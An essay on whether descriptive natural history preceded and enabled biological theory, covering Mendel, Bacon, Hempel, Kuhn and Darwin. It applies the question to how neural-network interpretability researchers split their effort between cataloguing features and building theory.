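# Did descriptive natural history come before biological theory and make it possible?

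## What the claim says and how history can test it

Natural history is the practice of collecting, naming, describing and classifying natural things, without necessarily explaining them. The name goes back at least to Pliny the Elder in ancient Rome. Writers began to use the word "biology" consistently only around 1800, as the historian Bruno Strasser (2012) points out in *Collecting Nature*, and it took another half century to catch on. By then naturalists had spent some three hundred years filling gardens, museums and herbaria (collections of dried plants). Most of the great theories of the life sciences came later. A theory here is a general account that explains many observations and predicts what people should find in cases they have not yet examined. Many people conclude from this order of events that any science must collect and classify before it can explain.

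The physicist Chad Orzel makes a strong version of the claim in his book *Eureka* (2014). He calls "stamp collecting", by which he means the patient gathering of specimens and data, "an essential step" toward deeper understanding. He offers Darwin as the best example and also cites Newton, who he says could not have formulated his laws without decades of earlier astronomical records.

This claim combines three claims of different strengths. The weakest, the chronological reading, is that description came before theory. The causal reading is that description helped bring theory about, and the necessity reading is that theory could not have come without it. The necessity reading implies the other two, but neither of them implies it. The difference matters to anyone planning research. If only the chronological reading holds, they can draw no advice from the history of biology. If the causal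 reading holds, cataloguing is one of several worthwhile uses of their effort. A rule that a young science must catalogue before it theorises requires the necessity reading.

Mendel's work on garden peas shows how much the readings can differ. *Experiments in Plant Hybridization*, which he read as a paper in 1865, describes crosses between varieties that differ in some clear-cut way, such as round seeds against wrinkled ones. The hybrids all resemble one parent. The other parent's character reappears in about one in four of the hybrids' own offspring, and Mendel found nearly the same ratio for all seven characters he tried (2.98 to 1 on average).

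Botanists had named and classified peas well before Mendel's experiments, so the chronological reading is true. But Mendel called the classification of his varieties difficult and uncertain. Experts put most of them in the species *Pisum sativum* and the rest in sub-species or separate species, while on the strictest definition no two belonged to the same species. He considered their places in a classificatory system "quite immaterial" to his experiments. He needed plants that differed sharply and bred true, and he found them himself by growing 34 varieties from seed merchants for two years and keeping 22. He could have found the ratio without the botanists' sorting of peas into species, so the causal and necessity readings both fail for that classification.

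The example is narrow, because Mendel did rely on other descriptive work. He credited earlier breeders of hybrids with valuable observations, and he looked among the legumes because of the structure of their flowers. He took the grouping of legumes as a family from botanists. Whether description helped him therefore depends on which description is meant.

### The standard story and Rutherford's remark

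The claim is persuasive largely because it fits a familiar story about the life sciences. Strasser summarises the story as general histories tell it. From ancient Greece to the late Enlightenment, students of living nature named and classified plants and animals, described their external form and internal anatomy, and at first took little interest in change over time. The work sped up in the Renaissance because travellers brought more things home and printers circulated the descriptions. A few people, including William Harvey, experimented, but experiment stayed marginal until the middle of the nineteenth century, when physiologists and embryologists took the study of life into the laboratory. Genetics and biochemistry followed after 1900, then molecular biology, and natural history dwindled.

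Two historians shaped the modern part of this story, William Coleman in a history of nineteenth-century biology (1971) and Garland Allen in one on the twentieth century (1978). Both described experimental studies of function overtaking morphology, the study of form. Coleman thought the change came from biologists importing the methods of chemistry and physics, while Allen thought it came from within biology, as a revolt against morphology.

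Neither engine runs on catalogues. If Coleman was right, the new biology owed its methods to physics and chemistry. If Allen was right, descriptive work mainly gave the experimenters something to react against. So the standard story, even taken whole, establishes the chronological reading and leaves the other two open. It is also a story about methods, with describing giving way to experimenting, and an experiment is not yet a theory. (Nor does everyone accept it whole: Strasser himself doubts that collecting ever lost its importance.)

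A one-line version of the same ranking is attributed to Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus: "All science is either physics or stamp collecting." It is uncertain whether he said it. Quote Investigator's *All Science Is Either Physics or Stamp Collecting* (2015) did not find the line in any book, article or interview of Rutherford's. The earliest trace it found is in a 1939 book, published two years after his death. In it, the physicist J. D. Bernal reported that Rutherford "used to divide science into physics and stamp collecting", but did not give his exact words. In 1952, a New Zealand journal credited the line to an unnamed person overheard after one of Rutherford's lectures.

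The best witness is Patrick Blackett, who was with Rutherford at Cambridge from 1921 to 1933. Rutherford's biographer John Campbell records in *Quotes By and About Rutherford* that Blackett repeated the sentence in a memorial lecture in November 1954. That was fifteen years after Bernal's book came out, and the book may have influenced Blackett's memory. Rutherford probably said something of the kind, but the wording and date are unknown.

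The joke is about which sciences rank higher, not whether description comes before theory. Campbell thinks it reasonably accurate, if tongue in cheek, for a time when chemists and botanists still spent much of their effort grouping things into categories. Chemistry World's *Mapping a spectrum of developments* calls it a false dichotomy because physicists collect large amounts of data too, and Orzel makes much the same reply. They are right about physicists, but the fact that every science collects doesn't settle whether collecting has to come first.

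### Four questions for each case

Four questions help to tell the readings apart in any particular piece of history:

1. Was there an earlier catalogue?
2. Did the theorist use it?
3. Did its makers work without a theory?
4. Could the theory plausibly have come without it?

A catalogue here is any organised body of descriptions, such as a flora, an anatomical atlas or a database of protein sequences. Dates usually show whether one existed before the theory. But it is easy to count a catalogue that describes the wrong things. In the case of Mendel's peas, for example, a list of species was not a list of inherited differences.

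Whether a theorist used earlier descriptive work is harder to establish. Letters, notebooks and citations help, and so does knowing which specimens the theorist had available. A theorist may get an idea from a catalogue or test a theory against it, or the catalogue may help persuade other people years later. Orzel's case for Darwin is largely about persuasion. He argues that the *Origin of Species* succeeded in large part because Darwin backed it with a great deal of concrete evidence. Evidence could help a theory succeed in this way even if its author got the idea somewhere else.

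The third question is what the compilers of a catalogue already assumed. What people notice and record may depend on what they already believe, a thesis philosophers call the theory-dependence of observation. If compilers chose what to measure because an earlier theory implied that it mattered, then theory came first and description was a middle step, even if the catalogue looks like a starting point. Probably no one can observe without any theory, so it is more useful to ask whether the compilers assumed the theory that the catalogue later supported, a rival to it, or only loose working ideas about which traits are worth recording.

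Nobody can rerun history to see whether a theory would have emerged without earlier descriptive work, so answers can only be more or less probable, but there is indirect evidence. If two people reached the same theory from different materials, neither set of materials was indispensable. If a theorist made the decisive observations personally, as Mendel did, the case that the theory depended on somebody else's catalogue is weaker. Sometimes one can also remove the catalogue's facts from the published argument and check whether the argument still holds.

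The interesting version of the claim is that a theory needed a large, systematic body of description, of a kind that people would not have assembled just to answer the theorist's own question. A stronger version, that the theory could not have come without certain specific volumes, will often be false. A weaker version, that it could not have come without any prior description, is close to a truism, since a theory needs something to explain.

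### Why interpretability researchers care

Whether description should come before theory is a practical question in interpretability, the research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their behaviour. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron. Researchers look in the activations for *features*, properties of the input that the network represents, such as whether a sentence is in French. They often treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, so that the further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Looking for features one neuron at a time tends to fail because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One possible explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features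 overlap, which does little harm as long as only a few are active at once.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for pulling the overlapping features apart. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, usually with many more entries than the layer has neurons, and rewrites each list of activations *a* as a sum

*a* ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

in which nearly all the weights f are zero. Training favours accurate rewriting and penalises the use of many entries at once. People, or other models, then look at which inputs switch an entry on and give it a label. The product looks a lot like a flora. It may not be the only possible one, however: Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that the method yields a sparse description that fits the data, without establishing that the description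 is unique.

Researchers have to choose how much effort to put into such catalogues and how much into theory, and they use biology as a precedent. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* urges them to borrow discovery strategies from the life sciences. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare interpretability to biology. They compare "learning mechanics", a hoped-for mathematical theory of how training shapes networks, to physics. They expect that interpretability would supply phenomena for the theory to explain, and that the theory would test assumptions that interpretability researchers now take for granted, including the idea that features are directions.

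If catalogues made the great biological theories possible, patiently labelling features in language models looks like the way forward, even though nobody can say where it will lead. If catalogues mattered less than their reputation suggests, researchers could spend years describing the wrong units. In an interview with Naomi Saphra, who studies how networks change during training, Quanta Magazine (2025) reported an evolutionary version of this worry, that structures in language models that seem important may be vestigial and no longer in use.

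### Timeline of the cases

The historical cases span a little over four centuries, and anatomy is the oldest of them.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1543 | The anatomist Andreas Vesalius publishes *De humani corporis fabrica*, an illustrated account of the human body |
| 1628 | William Harvey publishes his argument that the blood circulates |
| 1735 | The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus publishes the first edition of *Systema Naturae*, a classification of minerals, plants and animals |
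| 1753 | Linnaeus gives plants consistent two-word names in *Species Plantarum* |
| 1831–1836 | Charles Darwin collects specimens on the voyage of the *Beagle* |
| 1859 | Darwin publishes *On the Origin of Species* |
| 1865 | Mendel reads his paper on peas |
| 1935 | The physicist Max Delbrück, with Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and Karl Zimmer, publishes a physical account of gene mutation |
| 1944 | The physicist Erwin Schrödinger publishes *What Is Life?* |
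| 1953 | James Watson and Francis Crick propose the double-helix structure of DNA |
| 1954 | The physicist George Gamow publishes a scheme by which DNA might specify proteins |
| 1961 | Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei decipher the first word of the genetic code |
| 1966 | Biochemists complete the table of code words |

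## The case for description before theory

Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and statesman, stated outright in 1620 that natural history was necessary for theory. His *Novum Organum* set out a new method for the sciences. He published it with a short work, the *Parasceve* ("preparative"), on the natural history that the method would need. Even if every clever person who had ever lived took up philosophy together, he wrote there, they could make "no progress worthy of the human race" without such a history. Once they had one, investigating nature would be "the work of a few years". He appended a list of 130 histories for people to compile, on subjects from comets and clouds to baking and wine.

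Bacon wanted description to come first because he thought people leap from a few familiar cases to a sweeping principle and then interpret everything else to fit it. He expected a large stock of facts to slow them down, so that they would move from particulars to modest generalisations and only later to broad ones. In *Novum Organum*, he demonstrates the method by investigating what heat is. He lists more than two dozen hot things, including sunbeams and fresh horse dung, then similar things that are not hot, such as moonlight, and then things that are hot to different degrees. He rules out every property that fails to come and go with heat, and concludes provisionally that heat is a kind of motion.

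Naturalists can't claim Bacon as their patron without qualification. In the *Parasceve*, he dismisses the descriptions and pictures of species that filled the natural histories of his day as pleasant to browse but nearly useless to science. He wanted experiments and the working knowledge of trades instead. His tables of heat also start from a question, as a theorist's collection would. His forecast was badly wrong, since naturalists went on collecting for more than two centuries before Darwin published. His worry about premature theory holds up better and doesn't depend on the forecast.

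### A new field has no theory of its own

The philosopher of biology John Wilkins and the biogeographer Malte Ebach have given the position a more logical defence. Wilkins and Ebach (2013), in *The Nature of Classification*, reply to Rutherford's jibe about stamp collecting by making classification a precondition of explanation. Wilkins had already worked out much of the argument on his blog, Evolving Thoughts, in *Domains and theories in science* (2011), and he summarised the book there in *Natural classification* (2014). It goes roughly like this:

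1. When people begin to study a new field, nobody has a theory of it yet. This is true by definition.
2. They still have to pick out kinds of things and patterns among them, or a theory would have nothing to explain.
3. Sometimes they can borrow kinds from a neighbouring theory. Biochemists could start from the atoms and compounds of ordinary chemistry and refine the categories as they went.
4. Some fields have no neighbour close enough to help. Quantum mechanics does not tell anyone how to sort plants.
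5. In those fields the first classification must come from elsewhere: from the way human perception works, from practical traditions such as medieval herbalism, and from trial and error.

Wilkins thinks anyone who rejects this conclusion faces a "domain conundrum". If theory determined both what a field contains and what people can observe in it, nobody could start a field from ignorance, because they would need the theory to see the things it is about. New fields do start, so at least one of these assumptions is false. Wilkins rejects both as general rules but allows that they may hold in some fields.

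Some classifications made in this way are still better than others. Some characters help predict others. If nearly all known members of a group share a character, a newly discovered member will probably have it too. Wilkins and Ebach use the biological term "homologies" for these characters. Other characters, which they call analogies, provide no information beyond what was used to choose them. A classification built on homologies supports predictions. When those predictions succeed, the classification becomes what Wilkins calls "a call for Theory", because it raises the question of why the characters occur together.

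Their favourite example is clouds, which were once a byword for things that nobody could classify. *The classification of clouds* (Evolving Thoughts, 2012), an extract from the book, describes how the amateur meteorologist Luke Howard proposed seven classes in 1802. Three were simple (cirrus, cumulus and stratus), and four were intermediate or compound. Howard classified clouds by their apparent density, their height and whether they produced rain. He could not experiment on clouds and had no real theory of how they form, because such a theory required later work on heat and cyclones. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck drew up a rival scheme in the same year, also from observation alone. Howard's scheme won largely because of its terminology and signs, and it is the foundation of the system that meteorologists use today.

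Howard's cloud classification is good evidence that people can classify usefully before anyone has a theory, though weaker evidence that the theory needed the classification. His names let meteorologists communicate, which surely helped, but the example doesn't establish that whoever explained cloud formation used the seven classes to do it.

The general argument has the same gap. If nobody has a theory at the outset, the first classification cannot derive from one, but it doesn't follow that the first theory must derive from a classification. Somebody might import a theory from outside the field, or guess one from a handful of cases. A premise that is true by definition can't settle how the first theory arose, so the case for necessity has to rest on history. Wilkins half concedes this when he allows that, historically, every field may have begun with borrowed theory. He thinks several began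 without it, and names biological taxonomy, mineralogy, the classification of diseases and, more cautiously, the periodic table.

### The objection that all observation depends on theory

Many philosophers would reject an earlier step in the argument, the idea that one can classify without a theory. Norwood Russell Hanson wrote in 1958 that seeing is a "theory-laden" undertaking, and Thomas Kuhn soon took the idea further. On this view, Howard already had a theory before he looked at the clouds.

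In *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011), Wilkins replies that several different claims go by this name. He grants that nobody begins with a blank mind and that existing ideas influence at least some observations. He also accepts that scientists sometimes ignore awkward evidence, and that a stubborn scientist can always protect a favourite theory by blaming some other assumption. But he denies that accepted theory *determines* what people observe. If theory only biases them, they can still see things they did not expect and correct themselves.

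He also objects to using the word "theory" too broadly. In *More on phenomena* (2011) he reserves "Theory", with a capital, for the explanatory accounts that scientists build, and treats inherited dispositions, habits and training as something else. If the ability to notice movement counts as a theory, then everything does, and calling an observation theory-dependent becomes uninformative. By his test, a phenomenon is Theory-dependent only if nobody could observe it without using a Theory. Particle tracks in physics pass this test, but the temperature of hot metal does not, because swordsmiths judged it from the glow for centuries without the physical principles behind a thermocouple. He thinks most species don't pass either, since many that Renaissance herbalists named are still good species.

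A reader of that post reasonably asked which theory lets an observer recognise two observations as instances of the same phenomenon. Wilkins answers this kind of objection with a narrower claim, that observers need plenty of prior ideas but need not have a theory *of the field they are observing*. That claim is enough to allow description to come before theory, since a botanist can use prior ideas to recognise a petal without relying on the theory of common descent.

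The philosopher Catherine Kendig was less sure that the reply succeeds. Her review of the book, *John S. Wilkins and Malte C. Ebach* (Kendig 2015), calls the project ambitious and well motivated, and says that it would get around the problem of theory-laden observation "if successful". Her main complaint is that the book treats the real in one place as whatever is causal and important, and in another as whatever does not depend on an observer. She says this makes it hard to interpret the book's statement that two eighteenth-century French botanists, Antoine-Laurent de Jussieu and Michel Adanson, classified with "no real theory involved". The lack of clarity matters because classification before Darwin is the historical case the argument relies on most.

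The information scientist Birger Hjørland rejects theory-neutral classification altogether. In *The Purposefulness of Classification* (2025), he points out that astronomers no longer count Pluto as a planet and that DNA studies changed what ornithologists mean by the common blackbird. But Wilkins and Ebach can accept these cases, because in each one theory or new evidence revised a class that people had already drawn.

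Hjørland's point that classification depends on purpose is harder for Wilkins and Ebach to answer. He once asked students to suggest ways of classifying the people in the room. They offered nationality, blood type, preferred food and much else, until one said that it depended on what the classification was for. Wilkins later moved in this direction. In *50 words for snow 7 taxing attacks on taxa* he writes that a research question supplies a set of contrasting categories, and that these determine what the phenomenon is. Description can still come first, because a purpose is not a theory. But Wilkins and Ebach describe classification as passive, with the classes simply given by data and human perception, and that now looks too simple. A catalogue compiled for one purpose may be useless for another, as the botanists' species were for Mendel.

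### The microscope argument

Interpretability researchers came to a similar position for practical reasons. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs. They proposed spending thousands of hours on individual neurons and the connections between them, while most researchers were looking for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour.

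They cite the microscope as a precedent, arguing that scientists have often founded new fields after acquiring a tool that revealed finer detail, because the tool gave them new objects to study. Cell biology is a different inquiry from zoology, and more careful zoology would not have led to it. By their account, scientists made little use of microscopes for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia* (1665), a book of drawings that includes the first picture of a cell. Hooke's discovery was qualitative and still changed the world, so they think nobody should be surprised or embarrassed that early interpretability is qualitative too.

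They also noticed abstract patterns, which they call motifs, recurring in different *circuits* (small groups of features and the connections between them). They suspect that motifs will matter more than individual circuits in the long run, but expect the study of motifs to go better once researchers have a foundation of well-understood circuits. They therefore favour describing many particular cases before generalising.

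By description they mean making claims that could turn out false, as well as labelling. They treat a network as a biologist might treat an organism. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. The team made seven kinds of check on neurons that seemed to detect curves. They tried artificial curves, and they rotated images until one neuron stopped responding and its neighbour responded instead. They also set weights by hand to test their account of the mechanism, and this largely reproduced the neurons' behaviour.

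This patient observation turned up some neurons that the researchers had not expected and at first found puzzling. They eventually realised that each one responds to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other, apparently as a cue to where an object ends. These neurons are better evidence than curve detectors that description can supply ideas the observers lacked, because anyone might have guessed in advance that curve detectors would exist.

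The history of the microscope supports the case for description first less than it first appears to. *Zoom In* quotes an early cell theory, three claims that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, 174 years after Hooke's *Micrographia*. Schwann was right that the cell is the basic unit of living things, but badly wrong to think that cells form much as crystals do. Hooke's picture may have been indispensable to Schwann, but it did not lead quickly to a theory or prevent his error.

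Olah and colleagues also theorised before they had a full catalogue. They made three deliberately speculative claims, modelled on Schwann's: that features are the basic units of networks, that features connect into circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur in different networks. If features do recur, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. Otherwise, each catalogue describes one model and loses most of its value when engineers replace that model. In 2020 the team had only anecdotal evidence of recurrence.

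### Not knowing which hypotheses to test

*Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, 2024) gives a reason why young fields in particular should start with observation. In a mature field like physics, researchers might use gravitational waves to test general relativity against one specific rival. That works because they have good reason to think the truth lies among the few theories they are considering, and a single well-chosen measurement can distinguish between these. In a young field, nobody knows which theories to consider. A physicist in the 1800s who listed explanations for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics entirely. Researchers in a young field therefore first need to find out which hypotheses deserve consideration, and a single number carries too little information to help much with that.

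They also warn that numbers that look rigorous can mislead. Anscombe's quartet is a set of four small datasets that have the same averages, spreads and correlations but look very different when plotted. They think some interpretability papers define a metric and measure it carefully but never establish that it tracks the property of interest, and they include their own work in this criticism. When they tried a change in how they trained sparse autoencoders, the summary statistics looked promising, and they learned that the statistics were misleading only when they later inspected the features. They say they are not arguing against measurement, but they want qualitative results to be "first class citizens" that researchers keep going back to.

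The point about unknown hypotheses seems right to me as far as it goes, but the Sun is an odd example. Nineteenth-century physicists could have described the Sun for decades more without thinking of nuclear energy. The clue came from radioactivity, which other people discovered in laboratories on Earth. So a missing hypothesis may lie outside a field, and no amount of cataloguing within the field would reveal it.

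Another of their examples needs correcting, though the correction supports their case. They write that spectral lines, the sharp colours of light that each element gives off, only really became a quantitative subject when Niels Bohr connected them to the orbits of electrons, but physicists had already been measuring the lines precisely for decades. Johann Balmer found a formula for four of hydrogen's lines in 1885, without a theory of the atom, and Bohr's model of 1913 accounted for it. This is a good example of description before theory, although the description consisted of exact numbers.

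Looking before you test also doesn't require compiling a catalogue. Hooke didn't need a systematic survey of plant tissue to notice cells. A few striking observations may be enough to suggest what to test next, in which case a field could explore for a while and theorise early.

### The signal of structure

Qualitative research often has no statistical test for telling a discovery from an accident, so it needs another way to do it. Olah and Jermyn propose looking for what they call the *signal of structure*, a pattern in the observations that cannot have come from the measurement or any other outside source, and so must reflect something in the object itself, even if nobody yet understands what. They compare it to an informal version of statistical significance. In an ordinary significance test, a researcher checks whether the data fit a particular hypothesis better than chance would. Here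 the observer has no hypothesis, notices a pattern, and asks whether noise or the instrument could conceivably have produced it.

We can readily trust Hooke's observation of cells. A flaw in a microscope can produce glare or distortion, but not rows of small walled chambers, and random noise is far less orderly. The observation is reliable even if Hooke looked at hundreds of dull things and reported only this one. Cherry-picking ruins a weak statistical result because chance will produce a few such results in any large batch, but chance will not produce a picture like Hooke's in any number of tries a person could make.

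Saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that mattered most to a network's output, show how the reasoning can go wrong. In the crisp maps that some methods produce, much of the detail comes from the edges and shapes of the original picture, even though it looks like a view into the network's reasoning. Olah and Jermyn conclude that the maps' striking appearance is no evidence about the network, though not that the maps are worthless. When several things interact, as a network and its input do, an observer has to rule out the others before attributing structure to one of them.

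This is harder for networks than it was for Hooke. Wilkins, following the philosopher Ian Hacking, notes that people didn't need a theory of optics to establish that microscopes worked, because they could check them against things they could see directly. Nobody can see a network's features directly. Sparse autoencoders add a further difficulty, because order in an autoencoder's dictionary could come from the model, from the text the model was processing, or from the constraint that the autoencoder use few entries at a time. Editing the network and observing the effects, as Olah and colleagues recommend, is probably the closest substitute for direct observation.

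Even a clear observation establishes only that something is there. Hooke could be certain that the chambers he saw were real without any idea that the cell is the unit of life. Similarly, every entry in a catalogue could describe something real, yet the catalogue could still divide its subject in a way that no later theory will use.

### What the position predicts

If description has to come before theory, the historical cases should show it. The best known is Darwin's theory of common descent. In *The strange inversion of natural classification* (2010), Wilkins says that naturalists before Darwin classified without a theory, and that their classifications triggered theories, most notably Darwin's. Darwin's notebooks and sources can provide evidence for or against this causal claim about his theory.

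Almost any theory follows some prior observation, so the predictions below concern only large, systematic bodies of description that people compiled for reasons other than answering the theorist's question.

| Case | What should have happened if description must come first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification and evolution | Naturalists grouped organisms without assuming common descent, and Darwin drew on their groups in arriving at it | Darwin arrived at it from other materials and used the classifications mainly to persuade readers |
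| Anatomy and physiology | Harvey's argument for the circulation depends on structures that earlier anatomists had recorded for their own reasons | Harvey's own experiments and measurements carry the argument without the atlases |
| The start of molecular biology | Physicists made headway only when they took up descriptions that chemists, geneticists and others had built up | Physical theory told them what to look for, and they made little use of existing descriptions |
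| The genetic code | Attempts to deduce the code failed for want of data, and a growing body of description supplied the answer | Somebody deduced the code in advance, or theory told the biochemists which experiments to do |

One clear entry in the right-hand column would disprove the necessity reading, which is a claim about what every science must do. The causal reading could still be true if there were several.

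## The case for theory first and the case for no fixed order

The main objection to collecting first is that collectors must already have some basis for choosing what to record. The philosopher Karl Popper illustrated this in a lecture to physics students in Vienna in the 1920s. He began by telling them to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they had observed, and they asked what he wanted them to observe. In *Science*, the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) concluded that a bare instruction to observe is absurd, because observers need a task, an interest or a problem before they have anything to write down.

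### Nobody can record everything

Carl Hempel, another philosopher of science, made this into an argument in a textbook of 1966. His target was an economist's account of how a mind of superhuman power would do science. It would first record all the facts, "without selection or a priori guess as to their relative importance", and only then classify them and generalise. *Recent Problems of Induction*, a set of lecture notes, reproduces the passage along with Hempel's name for the mistake, the "narrow inductivist view". His objection goes like this:

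1. There is no end to the facts. Describing every grain of sand on one beach would already take for ever.
2. Collectors must therefore limit themselves to relevant facts.
3. Knowing the problem is not enough to tell them which facts are relevant, because almost anything might bear on it.
4. A tentative answer to the problem does tell them, because it implies that they should find some things and not others.
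5. So a hypothesis has to come before the collecting.

Hempel's example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in Vienna in the 1840s, who wanted to know why far more women died of childbed fever in one maternity division than in the one next door. One suggestion was that a priest terrified the patients when he walked through with a bell on his way to the dying. To test that, Semmelweis needed to know whether fewer women died when the priest took another route. Later he suspected that medical students were carrying matter from corpses on their hands, so he needed to know whether fewer women died when the students disinfected their hands. Each guess made different facts relevant, although the problem stayed the same.

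Popper required less than Hempel, since the first thesis in *Summary of Popper’s lectures at the LSE* is that science starts from problems, and a problem is not yet a hypothesis. Popper also granted that some observations come before any particular hypothesis, since the hypothesis is meant to explain them. But he thought those observations depended on an earlier hypothesis, and so on back through myths to inborn expectations. Murphy (2025) is right that this view downplays observation but does not eliminate it.

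### Darwin and Kuhn on facts without a theory

Darwin had made much the same point a century earlier. In September 1861, the economist Henry Fawcett defended the logic of the *Origin of Species* at a scientific meeting in Manchester, where another speaker seemed to regret that Darwin had not published just his facts. Darwin wrote in *To Henry Fawcett* that this made him laugh. He recalled that thirty years before, people often said geologists should observe and not theorise. Somebody had remarked that on this principle a man might as well count the pebbles in a gravel pit and describe their colours. Darwin found it odd that some people did not see that an observation must be "for or against some view" to be useful.

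The letter is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Darwin wrote it to a supporter in 1861, two years after publishing the *Origin*, about critics who wanted his facts without his theory. It records what he then thought good method was, and he may have worked differently as a young collector. "Some view" is also loose enough to include a hunch that two beds of rock are the same age, which is hardly a theory.

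An editors' footnote to Darwin's letters describes a more telling case. Hermann Trautschold, who worked in Moscow, had known for several years that the Jurassic fossils found nearby included many transitional forms. He attached no value to these specimens until he read the *Origin* in German, and then he published a paper on them. Without the theory, he might never have done so. But he already had the fossils, and had noticed that they were transitional, before he knew of any theory that made transitions important. So a theory can make a collection valuable even if it didn't guide the collecting.

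Thomas Kuhn agreed that people gather facts before they have a theory, but he had a low opinion of the result. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that a mature science works under a *paradigm*, an achievement that its practitioners accept as a model for further research. Until researchers have one, all the facts that might bear on their subject look about equally relevant, so they mostly collect what is easy to get. Kuhn's examples are natural histories of the kind Bacon wanted. Their compilers listed facts that later proved revealing, such as the result of mixing hot and cold liquids, alongside facts that were long too complicated for any theory to explain, such as the warmth of dung heaps.

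Kuhn also thought that these compilers left out things that later mattered. For example, when chaff jumps to a rubbed glass rod, it often bounces off again. Electrical repulsion causes the bounce, but hardly any early writers on electricity mentioned it, because it looked like a mechanical effect. Kuhn accepted that facts gathered with so little guidance had occasionally been clear enough to produce a first paradigm, as in ancient statics and geometrical optics. His position therefore fits the chronological reading of the claim about natural history, but makes the causal reading true only occasionally.

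### What a descriptivist can reply

The best reply is to accept Hempel's first two steps and reject the third. Collectors do need a rule for choosing what to record, but the rule doesn't have to be a hypothesis. "Record every flowering plant in the county and count its stamens" is a finite job, and a botanist can finish it without any idea why plants differ. Popper's version of the argument allows this, since he requires only a problem or an interest. Wilkins refuses to call inborn expectations like Popper's a theory, so here the two disagree mostly about how to use the word "theory".

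Hempel's own example, Semmelweis's work on childbed fever, counts against him. Semmelweis had a problem to solve only because the hospital kept records of deaths. In 1846, childbed fever killed 11.4 per cent of the mothers in the first division and 2.7 per cent in the second. The staff who kept the records were doing routine administration, not testing a theory of the disease. The records were a small catalogue, and they showed the difference that every later hypothesis was meant to explain. Hempel was right that Semmelweis needed hypotheses after that.

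A descriptivist can add that people who start from a hypothesis may answer their own question and miss everything else. Strasser describes how Jane Richardson, who had a master's degree in philosophy and some courses in plant taxonomy, joined a chemistry laboratory at MIT as a technician. In the 1970s, she surveyed by eye all the protein structures then known. She sorted them by recurring patterns, which she compared to motifs in Greek and American Indian weaving and pottery, and called the work a new natural history. She preferred looking exhaustively at each piece of data to writing a program that would answer one question and miss "the more significant answers". Her classification appeared on the cover of *Nature* in 1977. Her work depended on theory, since crystallographers had needed a good deal of physics to obtain the structures, but she was not testing a theory of the patterns.

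So the selection argument does not prove that theory must come first. But Kuhn's point about the chaff still holds, because any rule for choosing facts leaves some out, and collectors without a theory can't tell which omissions will matter. We have to look at historical cases to find out how often this has spoiled a catalogue.

The argument changes with neural networks because, as Simon and colleagues point out, researchers can measure every weight and activation at every stage of training. Researchers therefore don't have to decide in advance which numbers to keep. But they can't read billions of numbers, so they have to choose a way to summarise them. Those who use a sparse autoencoder assume that features are directions and that few are active at once, so they still rely on a hypothesis to select what matters, but they do so after recording the data.

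### General laws instead of a list of beetles

Two recent arguments in interpretability lean towards theory. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the field should look for general laws. They use an old distinction between *nomothetic* sciences, which move quickly from observations to laws, and *idiographic* sciences, which describe particular things in ever greater detail. They wonder whether researchers who count and categorise all of a model's features differ much from a biologist who names every beetle species in an ecosystem but learns nothing about how the beetles evolved or interact with their environment.

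Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a mild form of theory first. They accept that every science starts with observations and say that a field can pursue laws and descriptions together. They object to a field that is "forever just cataloguing rocks", so their disagreement with Wilkins and Ebach is about when to stop collecting.

They also give a mathematical version of the complaint. Suppose an explanation *E* assigns probabilities to observations x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Its *descriptiveness* is

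log P(x₁ | *E*) + log P(x₂ | *E*) + … + log P(xₙ | *E*),

which measures how well it predicts each observation separately. Its *co-explanation* is

log P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | *E*) − descriptiveness,

which measures how much better it predicts them together. If *E* is a mere list that treats every fact as independent of the others, the two terms are equal and co-explanation is zero.

But this formula does not fully separate lists from laws. A law that predicted every observation with certainty would also have a co-explanation of zero, because there would be nothing left to improve. The difference is that the law is short, while the list needs another line for each beetle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity among the most important virtues of an explanation, but they say that interpretability researchers have no settled way to measure it.

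They have a practical reason to want such standards. Two teams studied how networks perform the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, though both explanations seemed valid. More description of the same kind might not settle a dispute like this, but a law about which mechanisms training tends to produce could help.

Their historical claim, that fields with laws to test have tended to progress faster, is weaker. They give no examples, and physicists may have found laws sooner because their subject was easier. If so, imitating physicists won't speed up other fields.

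Comparing features to beetles also makes feature catalogues look more secure than they are, because anyone can see a beetle. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) instead compares features to subatomic particles, which physicists could not see and had to posit. If this comparison is right, a list of features, unlike a list of beetles, depends on a hypothesis about what a feature is. The particle comparison therefore seems to be a better argument for early theory than the beetle comparison.

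### A network's history

Naomi Saphra thinks that researchers cannot properly understand a trained network if they ignore its training. She made the case in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), whose title is her term for methods that look only at the finished model. She starts from the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's line that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. She told Quanta Magazine that the equivalent of evolution for networks is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps to reduce its errors.

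She argues that people who see a striking structure tend to invent a purpose for it. Evolution leaves behind structures that have lost their purpose, like the human tailbone, and others that were always side effects. Training could do the same. Language models rely on short runs of words early in training and show grammatical patterns later, so a structure from the early period might persist without doing anything useful.

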